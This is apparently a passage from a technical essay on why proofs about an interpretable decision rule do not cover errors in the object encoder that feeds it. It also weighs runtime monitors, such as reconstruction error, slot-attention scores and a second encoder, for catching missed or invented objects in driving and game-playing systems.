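A proof about the decision rule covers every list of objects the rule could receive, but it applies to the actual road only if the encoder's list matches the scene. If a pedestrian steps out and the encoder's list omits them, the rule may let the car drive on even though the proof is correct. Identifiability proofs could in principle help show that the list matches the scene, but ordinary photographs don't satisfy their assumptions.

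When several objects matter, even a good encoder can miss at least one of them in many scenes. If it finds each of five relevant objects with probability 0.95, independently, it finds all five in 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of scenes. To find all five in 99% of scenes, it would have to find each one about 99.8% of the time. In practice, misses are not independent, because fog or darkness affects all the objects at once. Depending on how the misses are related, the encoder could find all five in as few as 75% of scenes, if it never misses two objects in the same scene, or as many as 95%, if it always misses all five together.

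An incomplete list does not always lead to a wrong action. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with an extractor that missed objects 5% of the time and blurred their positions by about 3 pixels. Versions with a neural network in place of the tree learned to play about as well as before in every game but Kangaroo. But an agent in a game gets another chance in the next frame, and a good average score does not guarantee that every action is right. In their other experiments, the researchers used near-perfect lists from the game's memory, and they report that performance drops when extractors trained without labels replace those lists at test time. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) builds such extractors into SCoBots. Derstroff and colleagues also assume perfect extraction and leave the study of its quality to future work.

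The robustness margins that Bastani and colleagues computed protect the guarantee against a small error in a reported position, but not against a missing ball. The classifier's input may also not show that an object is missing. The system in *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* filters the detector's boxes and then fills any unused places in the list with zeros, so the classifier receives the same zeros in an empty place whether the filter dropped an object or there was none.

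If the encoder reports an object that isn't there, such as a pedestrian on a poster, the car brakes unnecessarily. This doesn't violate the braking property, so catching the error requires a second property that specifies when the car must not brake. Unfamiliar objects are harder to plan for. An encoder that knows only cars, cyclists and pedestrians may report an overturned trailer as a car or leave it out. Dittadi and colleagues also found that slot models can outline an unfamiliar object well but describe it badly, so the rule may receive wrong facts even when the mask looks right. An encoder with a reasoning shortcut can misname even familiar objects.

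### Can a monitor notice the errors?

A proof can't rule out these errors, but a system could check for them while it runs. One possible signal is reconstruction error, which Xie and colleagues use in their proofs. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, and restrict their claim to images that it rebuilds closely, assuming that it rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. A slot model with a pixel decoder already rebuilds its input, so it could run the same test on every image. If no slot holds the pedestrian, the rebuilt image should be wrong where the pedestrian stands.

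Whether the monitor detects a distant pedestrian depends on how it combines the errors across pixels. A pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 20 high fills 0.4% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. If the error there rises from 0.01 to 0.25, the image's average error increases only from 0.010 to 0.011, a change that ordinary differences between images could easily hide. Xie and colleagues instead use the largest error at any one pixel, with limits between 0.05 and 0.14. That measure would catch the pedestrian, but a single badly drawn leaf could also trigger the monitor.

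Some errors do not show up in the reconstruction. A slot that merges a pedestrian with a lamp post may reconstruct both perfectly, and a familiar-looking poster should be as easy to reconstruct as a person. In DINOSAUR, the decoder with the lower reconstruction error merged objects more often.

The attention shares in Slot Attention are a poor measure of confidence because they depend only on how the slots' scores compare with one another. If a patch scores 2 with one slot and −2 with another, the first slot's share is 0.982. If the scores are −10 and −14, the share is still 0.982, although the patch now fits neither slot. The scores before the softmax might be more informative. Detectors give each box its own confidence score, but raising the threshold to exclude more invented objects also excludes more real ones.

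Even a fairly good monitor would raise frequent alarms with the encoder from the example above. If it flagged 90% of the scenes with a missed object and 5% of the complete ones, it would raise an alarm in about 24% of all scenes, and about 3% of the scenes it passed would still have a missed object.

A second encoder might help more. If it also found 95% of objects and its misses were independent of the first one's, the two together would find all five objects in 98.8% of scenes. However, accepting every object that either encoder reports would also include the false detections of both. Xie and colleagues recommend training their detector on different data from the network it checks, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two don't make the same errors. Different training can make shared misses rarer, but both encoders may still miss a pedestrian in fog.
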